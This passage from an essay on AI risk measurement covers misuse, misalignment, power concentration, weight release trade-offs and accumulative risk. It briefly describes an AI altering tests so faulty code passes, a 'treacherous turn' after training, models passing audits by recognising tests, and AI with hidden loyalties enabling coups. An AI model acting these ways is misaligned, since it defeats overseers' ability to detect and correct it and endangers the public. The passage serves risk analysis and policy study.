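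Misuse also depends on intent. Most people with access to a dangerous model don't want to hurt anyone, and better benchmark scores don't change that. But more capable models can indirectly increase the number of attackers by making crime cheaper or by tempting people who previously lacked the skill.

Defences can determine whether a more capable model raises or lowers risk. A model that can find 80 of the 100 flaws in a program makes the program safer if the maintainers get it first and have time to fix what it finds, but more dangerous if attackers get it first. Maintainers have been slow to fix the flaws that AI has already found, so a head start of a few weeks may not be enough.

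Researchers can measure much of misuse risk by running uplift studies, counting how often safeguards fail under attack, and timing how long organisations take to install a fix. Intent is the hardest part to measure because people planning a serious attack try to hide it.

### Misalignment depends on aims and oversight

A misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious user. Grey and Segerie describe specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the wording of its instructions in a way its developers didn't want, such as changing a test so that its faulty code passes. They also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other aims once it is powerful enough to get away with it. The amount of harm depends on what the model is trying to do and whether anyone notices and can stop it.

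SaferAI's formula does not fit this risk well. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline rate from before AI existed. The formula also handles the number of attackers poorly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given a model a harmful hidden aim, and its developer runs 1,000 copies. The average is 10 copies with the aim, but either none or all 1,000 will have it. Among 1,000 unconnected human hackers who each have a 1% chance of success in a year, about 10 would typically succeed. A formula that multiplies averages gives 10 in both cases, though society could probably cope more easily with 10 successful hackers every year than with a 1% chance of 1,000 AI systems turning against it at once.

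Developers can measure oversight by telling a model to misbehave and counting how often their monitors catch it. This is useful evidence, but a model that misbehaves on instruction may be easier to catch than one with aims of its own. Audits of behaviour provide some evidence about a model's aims, but a model that recognises it is being tested can pass whatever its aims are.

A more capable model could do more damage if it were misaligned. How capability affects the chance of misalignment is less clear, since Kaplan's evidence about larger base models and Pachocki's about monitoring point in opposite directions. If a treacherous turn is a real possibility, observed misbehaviour could fall while the danger grows, so even a clear trend in audit scores would be hard to interpret.

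### Power concentration depends on who controls the systems

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many other people, including soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to keep working, and that those people can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work. They are most worried about AI systems that obey one leader regardless of the law, hidden loyalties built into systems used by an army or government, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest models.

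Power concentration doesn't depend much on how capable AI is in total. If one company's best model scores 150 on the capability index and three other companies' best models score 110, the leader has far more power than it would if all four scored 150, even though the best model is equally good in both cases. If the three followers then catch up, average capability rises from 120 to 150 and power becomes less concentrated.

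Some concentration of power is easy to measure. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. If four companies each own a quarter of the world's AI chips, the result is 0.25. If one owns 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52. But the result wouldn't show whether the same government could command all four companies, or whether anyone inside them could stop a chief executive from secretly changing a model. Someone would have to read contracts and laws and interview staff to find that out.

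People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments and companies have to take some account of ordinary people because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. That need weakens as AI takes over those roles. Power might end up with a few owners of AI, or no person might be in charge. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer pay for basic needs. Much of the remedy in that case would lie outside the AI companies, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

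Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single dramatic advance in AI capabilities. A capability index might stay flat for five years while businesses and ministries finished adopting existing models and people's influence shrank. Workers' share of national income, or the share of government revenue from wage taxes, would probably be a better warning than any test of the models.

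### One policy, opposite effects

These risks conflict most clearly over whether to release model weights. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, which usually prevents misuse better than publishing them. But it also leaves a few companies in control of the most capable systems, whereas published weights give universities, small firms and other countries models of their own to use.

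Publishing a model's weights could raise or lower the risk from misalignment. Outside researchers can study the weights in detail and may find problems that the developer missed. But a developer can shut down a misaligned model only if it holds all the copies.

Giving more people access to a strong model raises the risk of misuse and lowers the risk of power concentration, but the two effects don't grow at the same speed. Going from one organisation with access to five removes much of the leader's power and, if the five are chosen well, adds few potential criminals. Going from five to five million adds many potential criminals and reduces concentration much less. This makes limited sharing attractive, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend something similar.

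There are other conflicts of this kind. If a government merged all the leading companies into one project, they could stop rushing to release models before their rivals, which would probably help with misalignment. But the merger would also put the strongest AI in the world under one command.

Suppose a regulator nevertheless wants a single index. A panel gives each way of releasing a model a score for each risk, from 0 for no danger to 10 for the worst:

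| Risk | Open release | Closed release |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | 3 |
| Misalignment | 4 | 4 |
| Power concentration | 2 | 6 |

The regulator multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so a lower index means less risk:

| Weights for misuse, misalignment, power concentration | Open release | Closed release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Closed |
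| One third each | 4.0 | 4.3 | Open |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.75 | Open |

The panel's scores are the same in every row, so the policy depends on the weights. Open release comes out ahead unless misuse gets over a third more weight than power concentration. Someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics and someone who mainly fears dictatorship will choose different weights, and no measurement of the model would settle their disagreement.

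Even with equal weights, the overall ranking depends on how the panel numbered its scales. If the panel had given closed release a 4 instead of a 6 for power concentration, closed release would still rank as worse than open release on that risk, but its index would drop to 3.7, making it the safer option overall. To defend the 6, the panel would have to show that the step from 2 to 6 on power concentration is as bad as a four-point step on misuse, but the two risks have no shared unit like the one used to compare methane with CO2.

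Combining the three risks into one index does no harm when a policy reduces at least one of them without increasing the others, because any sensible weights then give the same answer. But a regulator doesn't need an index to see that such a policy is a good idea. Checking models for hidden loyalties, for example, should help against both misaligned models and coups, and it is hard to see how it would increase misuse.

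### Probability as a common unit

A defender of a single number could use probabilities instead of adding scores. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, whatever its cause, so its probability is a unit that all three risks share. Murray and colleagues chose probability partly for this reason, calling it the "minimum common denominator". Other modelers estimate how much AI reduces the cost of an attack, but cost mixes time, money and knowledge, while probability can always be defined.

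Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 2% from misuse, 5% from misalignment and 3% from power concentration. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 9.7%

This is a real total, with no arbitrary weights. It is slightly less than 10%, the sum of the three probabilities, because more than one catastrophe could happen. The three are probably not independent, though. Grey and Segerie point out that misuse can cause misalignment by corrupting a model's training, and that competition between companies makes every kind of risk worse. If the same events tended to produce all three catastrophes, the total could be as low as 5%. A defender could reasonably accept that range, which is still fairly narrow.

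The bigger difficulty is that definitions of catastrophe differ. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect about 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The same person could honestly give a high probability under California's definition and a tiny one under theirs.

Measuring risk by probability also means treating every outcome above the chosen level as equally bad. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes several meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). A 2% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people and a 2% chance of a permanent world dictatorship have the same probability but very different expected harms. To compare those harms, someone has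 to decide how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship, which is the same problem the regulator faces in choosing weights.

Even with an agreed definition, no instrument can measure the probability of catastrophe, and years without one provide little evidence about it. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%, and someone initially thinks they are equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, that person should still give the second expert a 28% chance of being right.

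The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 also depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made, whereas today's CO2 concentration is the same whether or not governments cut emissions next year. Companies and governments may also react to the estimate itself. If governments act because of a published estimate of 30%, the risk may end up much lower, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasters were wrong or their estimate led to the reduction.

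Estimates of this kind are still worth making. Making them forces people to be specific, and the results allow someone to compare a 1% risk of one disaster with a 0.01% risk of another. Forecasters can also practise on questions that are settled within months, which shows whose judgement is generally good. Jackson and colleagues add that two rough models may give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same safeguard above another, which may be all that a decision needs. Participants in their workshop expected the field to end up with many models for different questions, and considered that an advantage. Anyone who quotes a probability should say whose judgement it is and what they counted as a catastrophe, since two careful groups could look at the same AI systems and differ tenfold.

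### Does any part of AI risk build up?

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a superintelligent system does something abrupt and overwhelming. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken the institutions people rely on, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

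The risk of a decisive AI catastrophe doesn't build up as CO2 does. It depends on the abilities and aims of the most powerful system at a given moment, and on whether anyone can stop it. A thousand weaker systems don't add up to the same risk, and ten years without trouble don't use up anything like a carbon budget.

The accumulative kind looks more promising. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, when AI has filled public debate with fakes, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and made surveillance routine. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments busy with unrest at home can't work together. The attack does so much damage because of the harms that had built up before it.

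What accumulates in this story is lost resilience, and one could write a balance equation for it:

damage next year = damage this year + new harm − repairs

Suppose AI does 10 units of new harm a year and society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50, where repairs equal new harm. If it takes 60 units of damage to make society collapse, society survives, but if the threshold is 40, it collapses in the eighth year. If society repairs only 10% a year, the damage rises toward 100 and passes 60 in the ninth year. So even someone who could measure the yearly harm perfectly would need to know the repair rate and the threshold to predict whether society would collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds and early warning signs for future research, and nobody has proposed a unit for the damage.

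In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both get the repair term wrong because they describe feedback that makes the damage worse and leave out feedback that limits it. People who lose their jobs or are sick of fakes can vote, strike, sue, or stop using the products. If resistance grows with the damage, the damage may level off or fall.

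This criticism is largely fair, but Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path does include temporary recoveries. Resistance may also weaken just when people need it, since workers whose labour nobody wants can't strike effectively. Measuring AI systems can't show which of these forces is stronger, because that depends on politics.

Jedlička adds that the *expectation* of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists. Measurements of existing AI systems would not detect that danger. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Investors, voters or armies could react similarly if they believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence.

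Some sources of AI risk do accumulate. Copies of published model weights build up, although they become less dangerous as defences improve. Hospitals and power companies that hand work over to AI gradually lose the staff who could do it by hand, and training replacements takes years. Companies with the best models earn money that they can spend on more chips. Each of these could be measured, but the units differ (copies of a model, trained staff and dollars), and improving one can make another worse.

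For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh proposes central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated response to emergencies. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A strong central authority over AI would itself concentrate power, so the sector bodies would need to watch it too.
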